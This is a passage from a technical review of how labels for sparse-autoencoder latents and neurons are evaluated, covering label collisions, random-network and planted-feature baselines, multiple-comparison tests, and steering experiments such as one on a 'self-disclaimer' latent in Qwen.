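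McCann measures how far a label narrows down the choice of latent. With *N* latents in all, of which $n_\ell$ have the label $\ell$, the information in a label is

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_{\ell} \frac{n_\ell}{N} \log_2 n_\ell$$

Identifying one latent among 722 takes $\log_2 722 = 9.50$ bits. If every latent had its own label, the label would supply all 9.50. In this dataset, a label supplies 6.65 bits on average, or 70%. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely latents. The label "plural nouns", shared by 101 latents, accounts for $(101/722)\log_2 101 = 0.93$ of those bits, about a third.

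The experts' notes show that latents with this label differ. Some mention algebra or scientific text, and others mention several languages or a tendency to predict "are" and "were". An analyst who treated these latents as one "plural nouns" feature would find it active on plurals in algebra in one case and not in another, and might mistake the difference between latents for context dependence.

Detection cannot reveal a collision because it tests one latent at a time. McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares a latent *f* with others that are often active on the same text:

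1. Find the *k* latents whose active tokens overlap most with those of *f*.
2. For each such latent *g*, collect texts $t^+$ that activate *f* but not *g*, and texts $t^-$ that activate *g* but not *f*.
3. Give the judge the label of *f* and ask how likely each text is to activate the latent.
4. Count how often the judge gives $t^+$ the higher probability.

If $J(t)$ is the judge's probability for text *t*, the score is

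$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{g} \Pr\left[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\right]$$

A label that fits both latents equally well should score about 0.5. McCann estimates that the test takes roughly 32 times as much compute as one detection score, with eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each. An alternative that takes less compute is to divide a label's detection score by the number of latents that share the label. This would divide the score of "plural nouns" by 101, but a labeller could avoid the penalty by rewording the label slightly for each latent.

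Lamsiyah and colleagues set a similar standard in their survey. They count a description as moderately supported if it predicts activations on unseen active and inactive examples. For stronger support, it must also pass tests with difficult counterexamples and distinguish the latent from similar ones.

McCann wrote no new labels and did not try the discrimination score. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide more than the experts' did, but the study does not measure this. The dataset combines 470 latents from Gemma with 277 from Pythia. Removing the one reported duplicate would leave 746, but the dataset has 722, and the difference is unexplained.

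The 82.1% is not a good estimate for SAEs in general, because the experts labelled many Gemma latents on closely related topics. The calculation also treats a latent's location as unknown, although an analyst normally knows which layer it comes from. The 101 "plural nouns" latents are spread over 18 places in the two models, so location would separate many of them. It would not help with the ten latents labelled "she", which all come from the same place. On the other hand, McCann counts only exact matches, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different labels even though they mean nearly the same thing.

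Some collisions may not be mistakes. A network could represent plural nouns in several layers, and the same label would then be correct for a latent in each layer. If two latents are active on exactly the same text, no description of their inputs can distinguish them, and any difference must be in how they affect the network's output.

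## Checking labels on random networks and on networks with known contents

A label can predict activations on new text even if the network never learned what the label describes. Someone who labels a latent "coffee" usually means that training gave the network a representation of coffee, and scores on ordinary text don't test that. Shuffling the labels, as Chen did, only checks whether the judge uses them.

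Two further controls come closer to testing whether the labels are correct. An analyst can repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network and see whether the scores drop, or apply it to a system built with known contents and count how many of them it labels correctly.

### Labels for untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the first control on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on five versions of the models:

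- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with random values for all its weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- a model with the same kind of random weights but the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that stand for tokens when they enter the network;
- "step 0", the model at its random starting point before any training;
- a control in which the trained model received fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word never had the same vector twice.

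For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 latents and then judged them by fuzzing. The researchers measured how well its answers separated correctly marked examples from incorrectly marked ones. In Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained model and the three random versions largely overlapped, and only the noise control was near chance.

The high scores on random networks are not necessarily errors. A random transformer still gives each token its own consistent vector, and random weights do not destroy that information. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are feature directions and only a few entries of $z$ are not zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

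$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The features now have new directions, the columns of $WD$, but the same few features are active. An SAE can find them, and "the word 'papers'" may be a good label for one of them.

Text therefore already contains sparse structure, which random layers may simply pass on. The algebra leaves out the network's nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random two-layer networks could make their inputs look sparser. They did not determine which effect matters more.

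What the random networks lack is latents that go beyond single tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is token *t*'s share of the latent's total activation in its top examples. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models. It was generally lower in random models, whose latents did not become more complex with depth.

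In the random versions of Pythia-6.9B, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse labels. The trained model also had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their labels well. These latents are better evidence of learned content than a high average score.

Some labels for the random networks were wrong. In a model with random weights and random embeddings, one latent activated on "Stark" in all its top examples, as in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label was about "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". This is the same mistake as in the coffin example, but the analyst can catch it without test phrases because a network with random weights cannot have learned what authority is. The share of such labels on a random network would roughly indicate how often a labeller assigns a concept to a latent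 that only responds to a string.

### Where training makes a difference

Other comparisons do separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues report that Bricken and others (2023) found clearly better label scores for a trained one-layer transformer than for a random one. Heap and colleagues found a similar difference in their own smallest model, Pythia-70M, whose random versions had relatively low scores. The gap was narrower in larger models.

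Dictionary size may be part of the reason. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as its layer had dimensions, or 32,768 for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. The largest SAEs had about five latents for every token in the vocabulary, enough to give many tokens a latent of their own.

Karvonen and others (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare and has a meaning of its own, so a latent for the word already looks like a latent for a concept. In chess, however, a knight fork depends on where several pieces stand and need not be rare.

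If they are right, a random network is most useful as a check when a concept has its own word, as coffee does. When no single token expresses the concept, a high score is already harder to get without training. Heap and colleagues conclude that average label scores are poor evidence that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

### Random parts in the autoencoder

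One can instead keep the trained network and randomise the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes three such baselines. One freezes the decoder directions at random values, and another freezes the encoder weights. The third, a "soft-frozen" decoder, lets each direction move during training but keeps its cosine similarity to its random start at 0.8 or higher. The table gives results for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

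| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of best single latent | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The test in the third column picks the latent that best detects a concept, such as a profession or a language. Guessing would score 0.50. The editing score measures whether swapping latent values changes one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

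The label scores closest to the trained SAE's came from the soft-frozen decoder, at 0.88 against 0.90. But that baseline is less random than it sounds. Its encoder trains freely, so it can learn when each latent should be active. Its directions also have more room than the 0.8 limit suggests. If *r* is a latent's random start and *f* is a feature direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1, then

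$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

is allowed, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the feature. The frozen encoder is a stricter null, and there only about 30% of latents had label scores above 0.7.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that the baselines match trained SAEs, which is too strong. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent accuracy and in 20 of 30 on editing, though many of the gaps are small. A label score of 0.88 is therefore hard to interpret without a randomised SAE's score on the same layer.

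### Searching thousands of units

The frozen SAEs for Gemma had 73,728 latents, and the single-latent test used the one that best fitted the concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* points out that with so many candidates, some will match a concept by chance. Anyone who searches a network for "the sentiment neuron" or "the coffee latent" faces the same problem.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a well-known 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces this mistake with a BERT model whose weights are random. An uncorrected analysis of the model's responses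 to 300 sentences from film reviews found directions in several layers that correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive.

Suppose an analyst has 300 sentences and looks for the unit whose activation correlates most strongly with sentiment. The table shows how strong the best correlation would be, ignoring its sign, if no unit were related to sentiment. These values hold if the units are independent and chance correlations follow a normal curve.

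| Units searched | Typical best correlation | Correlation needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

The best of 10,000 units would typically reach a correlation of 0.23 by chance alone. The same correlation would be impressive for a unit chosen in advance, since it would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. The last row covers about as many units as the full set of SAEs that Ronge and colleagues studied.

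Real units are not independent, and SAE latents are zero on most inputs, so the table's thresholds are only a guide. A permutation test avoids these assumptions by using the actual activations:

1. Find the best correlation among all the units, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the sentiment labels among the sentences. This breaks any link with the activations but leaves the activations themselves unchanged.
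3. Search all the units again and record the best correlation, $T_b$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 *B* times.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the p-value for a test of this kind, whatever statistic *T* the analyst chooses:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The third step has to repeat the whole search, because recomputing the correlation only for the winning unit would treat it as the only candidate and make the p-value far too small. If the examples are tokens, the labels from each text should stay together in the shuffle, because tokens from the same text are not independent.

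A low p-value shows that some unit is related to sentiment, but not that training created the relation. Testing that requires a random network as the null. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this comparison for probes, using 100 random copies of each model. Sentiment probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. One likely reason is that a random network preserves which words are present, and words such as "terrible" indicate sentiment. A probe direction labelled "sentiment" might then encode little more than a weighted list of words.

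Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in BERT's middle layers. The result was more favourable for geography. In Pythia-160M, a linear probe on the embeddings of place names explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. With random layers on top of those embeddings, this fell to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. The embeddings therefore already contained some of the spatial information, and the trained layers added to it.

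A null must also destroy the structure that the analyst wants to test. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, sort the 50 image patches that most activate a neuron into clusters. They shuffle the cluster labels to test whether the clusters match the image classes, which works. They also rotate the patches' vectors at random to test whether the clusters are real. But a rotation leaves every distance between the vectors unchanged, so the rotated patches form the same clusters and cannot show how clustered an ordinary neuron's patches would look by chance.

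### Functions with a set rule

Random networks can expose false discoveries, but they cannot show how often a labeller finds content that is really there, because that requires knowing the content in advance. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 2,000 small functions with set rules. They include 140 synthetic neurons, each of which returns a number for how closely a word relates to a topic such as plants and botany. Another 60 respond to either of two topics, such as winter sports or time and duration, as a polysemantic neuron would. Other functions have exceptions, such as one that returns a country's capital unless the country is in Asia.

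The labeller can try inputs and see outputs, but cannot see the rule. A language model checks a description in words by using it to pick the function's real input and output from three candidates. The best labeller, an agent that chose its own inputs, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The descriptions usually captured a function's general behaviour but missed local details.

That kind of error is easy to mistake for context dependence. If a description leaves out the exception for Asia, the function will seem to change its meaning for Japan, just as the first-letter latent seemed to do for "short".

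The 48% figure comes from agents built on 2023 language models, and current ones would probably do better. The answers are also not quite exact, because a language model, Vicuna-13B, simulates each synthetic neuron. It gave an average score of 0.85 to words that people had linked to the neuron's topic, and 0.08 to words from other topics. Some apparent labelling errors could therefore be errors in Vicuna's scores.

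Other benchmarks use networks built to have known contents. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to build them. Researchers can compile a simple program into the weights of a network that runs it exactly, or train an ordinary network under constraints that make its computation match an explanation chosen beforehand. Compiled networks may be too easy to interpret. If the compiler gives each variable in the program its own direction, there is no superposition, and an analyst who succeeds on the compiled network could still fail on a trained model.

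The output units of an ordinary image classifier can also be used to check labels, since training assigns each one a class. Oikarinen and colleagues included such units when they compared scores. But the class is what the unit is supposed to detect, which may not be what it actually detects. If a "cow" unit relied mostly on grass, the accurate label "grass" would be marked wrong.

Checking labels against experts' explanations of a trained network is a weaker test than checking them against a known answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that an interpretability agent's agreement with experts can hide deeper problems, because the correct explanation is often unclear. The paper instead proposes testing whether components with the same description can replace one another in the network.

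### Planted features

Researchers can test SAEs on synthetic data built from known features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and the right level of sparsity, so in principle it could have found every feature.

When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A close variant, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200, though it explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so good reconstruction did not show that an SAE had found the right features.

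This is a harsh test, with 32 features for every dimension. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Its features form hierarchies, so a feature for golden retrievers, for example, could be active only when the feature for dogs was. Some features also tend to occur together. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, because a real model probably has more features than any SAE has latents.

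Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each latent to the planted feature it resembled most and scored it as a detector of that feature. The best design, a Matryoshka SAE, had an average F1 of about 0.88. Probes trained on the correct labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.97. Allowing more latents to be active at once raised recall but lowered precision.

Every planted feature has one fixed direction and one fixed meaning, so any apparent context dependence here would come from the SAE. An analyst who named each latent after its best-matching feature would still find latents active on some inputs without the feature and inactive on some inputs with it.

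Stronger correlations between features made the SAEs reconstruct better but detect slightly worse. This fits earlier evidence that SAEs merge features that often occur together.

It is hard to know how far such results apply to language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list several patterns that their benchmark shares with SAEs for real models. In both, for example, probes beat latents as detectors, and Matryoshka SAEs have better latents despite worse reconstruction. But the benchmark assumes that every feature is a single direction, and nobody knows how many features a real model has or how they are related.

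*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, on real activations, TopK SAEs with frozen parts did about as well as fully trained ones, so TopK's advantage on planted features did not carry over. Failures on planted features are probably more informative than successes, because an SAE that misses features when all of its assumptions hold is unlikely to do better when they do not.

Planted features can also be used to test benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. One measure removes the latents most closely tied to an unwanted concept and checks how much less biased a probe becomes. With 500 latents removed, scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. With large numbers of latents removed, SAEs that had recovered the planted features better also tended to score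 lower.

Chanin could not test label scoring this way, because planted features have no names in ordinary language. The scores were repeatable, with a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004 over five runs on one Gemma SAE. This does not show that they were accurate, since a judge that made the same mistakes every time would be just as consistent.

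## Testing a label by changing the unit and watching the output

The inputs that activate a unit are not enough to show what the network uses it for. In an early demonstration, *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained a network to work out the curvature of simple surfaces from the shading in images. The units developed receptive fields (the patterns of light that drive a unit) much like those of neurons in the visual cortex. Researchers commonly took those neurons to be edge or bar detectors, and nobody had connected them with shading. An analyst with only the receptive fields would have labelled the network's units "edge" and "bar", although the network was trained to report curvature.

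Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that researchers should also study a unit's projective field, its connections to units at later stages. The label "bar" might predict a unit's activations perfectly on new images, in which case the kind of score used for GPT-2's neurons could not show that the label was wrong. Testing the label against the projective field requires changing the unit and observing the effect downstream, which is Freiesleben's second condition. Huang and colleagues intervened on GPT-2 XL and found that labels with high scores can fail such a test.

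### Ablation and steering

Suppose a latent has activation $f_i$ and a decoder direction $d_i$ of length 1. To give it a new activation $f_i'$, an analyst changes the layer's activations *a* to

$$a' = a + (f_i' - f_i)\, d_i$$

Ablation sets $f_i'$ to zero. Clamping sets it to a chosen high value. Steering adds a fixed amount *c*, whatever the latent was doing before:

$$a' = a + c\, d_i$$

Steering also works for a probe direction or a single neuron. If the label "coffee" is correct, ablating the latent should make words about coffee less likely where it was active, and steering with a positive *c* should make them more likely elsewhere.

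Some experimenters instead decode the changed latents with the SAE and replace *a* with the result. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that this also deletes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the measured effect mixes the edit with the SAE's errors. The equations above avoid this problem.

The strength *c* only means something relative to the length of *a*. If $d_i$ is perpendicular to *a*, then

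$$\frac{|a'|}{|a|} = \sqrt{1 + \left(\frac{c}{|a|}\right)^2}, \qquad \cos(a', a) = \frac{|a|}{|a'|}$$

A push as long as *a* makes the activations 41% longer and turns them by 45 degrees. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered layers where the average activation length was about 1,577 in one small Qwen model and about 35 in a Llama model. A push of 10 is therefore negligible in the Qwen model and substantial in the Llama model.

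Another way to choose the steering strength is by its effect. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) raised it until the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities reached a set value. They used values of 0.25 and 0.5. Raising these to 0.5 and 1 barely changed the results but made more of the text incoherent.

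An effect is hard to interpret without controls. An edit that should change nothing reveals any damage from the procedure itself. A push of the same size in another direction shows whether the direction matters, and unrelated tasks show whether the effect is specific to the label. For the "coffee" latent, the last two controls would test whether a push in a random direction also makes the model mention coffee, and whether the steered model can still explain how to change a tyre.

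### Labels written from effects

Analysts can also write labels from effects in the first place. Gur-Arieh and colleagues do this in two ways. The first, VocabProj, needs only the weights:

$$w = W_U\, \text{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and LayerNorm rescales the activations just before this step. The largest entries of *w* belong to the tokens that the latent would promote if no later layer changed its effect. The second method, TokenChange, clamps the latent to a high value on 32 random passages and lists the tokens whose logits change most. A language model then writes a label from either list.

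To test whether a label described a latent's effect on the output, the researchers had the model continue prompts such as "I think" while they steered that latent, and again while they steered each of two other latents. A judge then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. For latents in the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, labels written from top-activating examples scored 49.2%, while the output-based VocabProj and TokenChange labels scored 56.5% and 54.9%. Labels from inputs therefore carry some information about effects, but less than labels from outputs. On a test of inputs, the order reversed. Labels that combined all three sources did best on both tests.

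Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared 100 pairs of labels by hand for latents whose labels had passed both tests. Each pair had an input label from top examples and an output label from VocabProj. The two labels were similar in 41% of pairs. In 23%, the output label was a broader version of the input label, and in another 23% the labels described different but complementary aspects. The remaining 13% had no clear relation.

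One of their latents activates on sentences about competition in business and finance and promotes words about war, which together suggest trade wars and bidding wars. An analyst who labelled it "business competition" would find its effects under steering odd, and one who labelled it "war" would find it active on sentences without any fighting. The first label covers only the latent's receptive role and the second only its projective role, so neither finding would mean that its content changes with context.

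Labels based on a latent's effects can also suggest inputs that activate it. Some latents look dead because no text in the analyst's corpus activates them. Using prompts built from the output lists and labels, the researchers activated 62% of such latents in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in the hidden-neuron blocks. But in 73% of the successes, the prompt was only a beginning-of-text marker and a single token, so the result does not show that these latents do much in ordinary text.

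VocabProj and TokenChange describe only effects that can be expressed as a list of words, so both would probably give a meaningless label to a latent that tracks a token's position in the sentence.

### Latents that read and latents that write

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure how far each latent is tied to the input and to the output. They start from $\ell$, the 20 tokens that the decoder direction promotes most. If *T* is the set of tokens that activate the latent most strongly, the input score is

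$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap \ell|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they steer strongly after the neutral opening "In my experience," and take whichever token in $\ell$ now ranks highest among the model's predictions. With rank *r*, probability *p* and a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens,

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

They scored 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. Those in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to show the reverse. Latents in between scored low on both, though they may still do more than the scores suggest. Both scores depend on the same list of 20 tokens, so they miss any latent whose role such a list cannot capture.

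A latent in layer 8 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. With strong steering, the model wrote "school" repeatedly. Arad and colleagues count this as a failure to steer, since the model did not write about the concept "primary". But "school" is a likely next word after "primary", so we would expect this output if the latent's label were "the current word is 'primary'". The experiment therefore arguably supports that label. A latent for "hair" in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it made the model describe a girl with messy hair.

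Even latents with high scores on both sides often behave like the "primary" latent. Steering one whose top promoted token is "contact" made the model repeat "lenses". So before judging a label by steering, an analyst has to decide whether the label describes a word the model has just read or a word it is about to write, because the two readings imply different steered text.

The output score is useful for steering. Keeping only latents that scored above 0.9 raised the average number of concept words per generated text from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. On AxBench, a standard test of steering methods, Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement for SAEs, but that figure compares their filtered latents with scores others had published earlier. In their own rerun, filtering raised the SAE score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, an 86% improvement, and from 0.387 to 0.470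 at layer 31, a 21% improvement. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored above 1.07.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds a related problem with latents chosen by statistical ranking. Steering with more of the top-ranked latents did not steadily improve results, and beyond some number it made them worse. This was apparently because some high-ranking latents had little effect or the wrong effect.

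### Reading both roles from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, look for both roles without running any text. They multiply a latent's encoder weights by the model's token embeddings to score each token that might switch the latent on. For the decoder, they use the same projection as VocabProj, and they also project the decoder direction into the next layer's attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between positions. A latent may change what a position attends to, or how much attention it receives, without being tied to any recognisable word.

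Liu and Deng call a latent semantic if its ten top tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its logits are concentrated on few tokens. About 24% of latents in Gemma-2 2B and 26% in the 9B model passed on the decoder side. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs, which were set at each measure's median in one layer. In that layer, an eighth of the latents would pass if the three measures were independent, and half would pass if they agreed perfectly. The differences between layers are more informative, because they changed little when the cut-offs moved.

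In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no latents in the early layers passed on the decoder side, but over half of those in the last layer did. On the encoder side, the share that passed was very high at first and negligible after the first third of the network. This agrees with Arad and colleagues' steering results. In Gemma-2, which uses the same matrix to read tokens in and write them out, both shares were high at the start and end of the network and low in the middle.

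The researchers tested the decoder labels by removing 100 semantic latents per layer, each on the text that activated it most, and measuring the change in the logit of the latent's top token. As a control, they removed a non-semantic latent of matched size that was active at the same position. The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. Median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 logits, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. The weights therefore predict effects on real text. But the test measures only one token's logit for each latent, so it provides little information about what the other three quarters of the latents do.

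### A disclaimer latent at five strengths

Analysts who test a label by steering usually steer one latent at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that this covers one cell of a larger grid. The rows are conditions (one latent, several latents together, or a random direction), and the columns are negative and positive strengths.

They compared answers to introspective prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", with answers to practical ones about recipes and car repair, and ranked latents by how well each separated the two sets. One high-ranking latent in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, number 26221, was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because the answers that activated it most strongly contained phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They then steered this latent while the model answered eight questions about itself, including "Are you sentient?", 12 times each. Word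 variety in the table is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, relative to the same ratio for unsteered answers. An answer counts as intact if it has enough variety and never repeats a run of five words.

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Flagged as broken by the usual detector | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
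| Word variety | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Intact answers | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

Steering towards the latent made disclaimers rarer and then eliminated them, whereas a latent that encoded disclaimers should have produced at least as many. At +500 the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, saying in one answer that it was "deep in contemplation and introspection". Contemplative words rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes the latent only in its usual range, and that disclaimers and contemplation are two surface forms of one direction.

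A better label might cover both. The researchers gave the latent's top unsteered answers to two copies of Claude Opus 4.7 without saying where the text came from. Both copies described the answers as introspective reflection, and neither mentioned disclaimers. A small chatbot asked about its inner life will usually deny having one, so a latent for introspective talk would often be active on denials. With more of the same content, the model might drop the denial and keep the introspection. On this reading, the latent's content is the same at every strength, and the first label was wrong in the way Lormand thought *cup with coffee* was.

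Labels written from the steered answers added that the contemplation was "applied indiscriminately to any topic". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because half of the steered answers responded to prompts about soup, engines and tyres, while the unsteered answers were all introspective.

Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were intact, so the contemplative voice was seldom fully coherent. The result was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B-it, where latent 3997 had a similar label, about disclaimers and comparisons with humans. At a strength of −200, the share of answers written as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, while the share with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%. Word variety was 0.98, and 88.9% of the answers were intact.

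Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen treat this as one voice replacing another, but at least 61% of the answers must have had both. Suppressing a disclaimer latent should reduce disclaimers, so this part of the result fits the label, but the label gives no reason to expect the "we".

For another Qwen latent, labelled "humans creating art", the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary rose from 0% at −1000 to 98.6% at +500 and stayed above 90% at higher settings. For one labelled "metaphysical questions", the share fell from 51.4% at +500 to 1.4% at +1000. However, 88.9% of the answers at +1000 were word loops or other broken text, so the fall may not be another switch.

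### Three latents at once, and random directions

Two other Qwen latents had labels about the philosophy of mind and wonder. Suppressing just one of these latents or just the disclaimer latent at −500 left recipes and repair instructions usable. Suppressing all three at −500 sometimes left only the format. A recipe for tomato soup had a heading, a difficulty level and a list of ingredients, but it had made-up codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of content.

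None of the three labels predicts trouble with soup. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen infer that the latents can stand in for one another, and that the model needs at least one of them to fill a text with sensible content. A simpler explanation is that three pushes add up to a bigger one. The three directions are nearly perpendicular, and their sum has length 1.91, so a joint strength of −500 is a push of about 956. The fair comparison is with a single latent at −1000. The researchers also pushed the activations along 50 random directions at that strength:

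| Condition in Qwen | Length of activations, relative to normal | Cosine with normal activations | Answers with placeholder codes | Flagged as broken | Word variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy latent, −1000 | 1.57 | 0.64 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| Three latents, −500 each | 1.50 | 0.64 | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Random directions, −1000 | 1.58 | 0.64 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |

The placeholder codes are far more common with the three latents than with random directions, so the size of the push cannot explain them. Five other sets of three latents, matched for size and unrelated to introspection, produced no placeholder codes in 360 answers, but the detector still flagged between 8.3% and 54.2% of their text as broken.

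Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also claim that latent directions damage unrelated tasks, while random directions of the same size do not. In Qwen, this holds only for the placeholder codes. By the usual detector, the random directions did more damage, and they reduced word variety as much as the single latent did. The claim fits the other models better. On practical prompts in Llama, suppressing random directions broke 0% of answers and left word variety at 0.90. Suppressing one latent broke 12.5% and left word variety at 0.27, and suppressing three broke 20.8% and left it at 0.30. In Gemma, three latents at +200 broke 58.3% of the practical answers, and random pushes of the same size broke 1.7%.

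The evidence that the three latents matter jointly is weaker. In Qwen, the 95% confidence intervals for 7 of 72 and 1 of 90 overlap slightly. In Llama, suppressing one latent with an equally large push did about as much harm as suppressing three, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Broken text that passes the usual checks

The usual detector flags an answer that has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word at least six times in a row, or contains 21 identical characters in a row. It misses text that repeats whole phrases. When the researchers steered all three Qwen latents at +500, it flagged none of the answers to practical prompts, although word variety had fallen to 0.35 and none of them was intact.

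Another common check is how predictable the steered text is to the unsteered model. For a text of *T* tokens, this is the average negative log-likelihood:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A low NLL is an unreliable sign of sensible text, because repetition is easy to predict and a coherent change of voice can be hard to predict. A limit of twice the normal NLL would reject the disclaimer latent's output at +500, which had an NLL 6.8 times normal. The same limit accepted plainly junk answers at +1000, which had NLLs of 1.5 to 1.7 times normal.

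Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried to estimate how common such switches are. They swept 50 Qwen latents, generating 12,000 answers, and applied a rule they had fixed beforehand that used both checks. The rule picked out one latent, but its steered answers were repeated words separated by commas, which none of the detector's three rules catch. The rule also could not have picked out the disclaimer latent, because it required a latent's typical vocabulary to become rarer, and the disclaimer latent's typical vocabulary became more common. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore give no estimate of how often labels fail in this way.

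Word variety caught these cases, but it is not enough on its own. One of the five unrelated sets of latents had a higher than normal variety of 1.17, yet the detector flagged over half of its answers. The researchers also have not checked their thresholds against human judgements. Reading a sample of the text at every strength is still the safest check.

### States the network never enters

Strong steering may put a network into a state that no input would produce. A label describes what a latent encodes when the network processes real text, so a latent could fit its label perfectly on such text and still have strange effects when steered far outside its normal range. Similarly, scaling up a layer's activations caused an image classifier to misclassify a cougar as a cheetah.

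The Qwen experiments are open to this objection. No latent's average activation over whole answers was more than 31.55 higher on introspective answers than on practical ones. If the decoder directions have length 1, as is usual, a push of 500 is more than 15 times that difference, though activations on single tokens can be much higher than the average. The strongest single-latent pushes also turned the activations by about 50 degrees (a cosine of 0.64).

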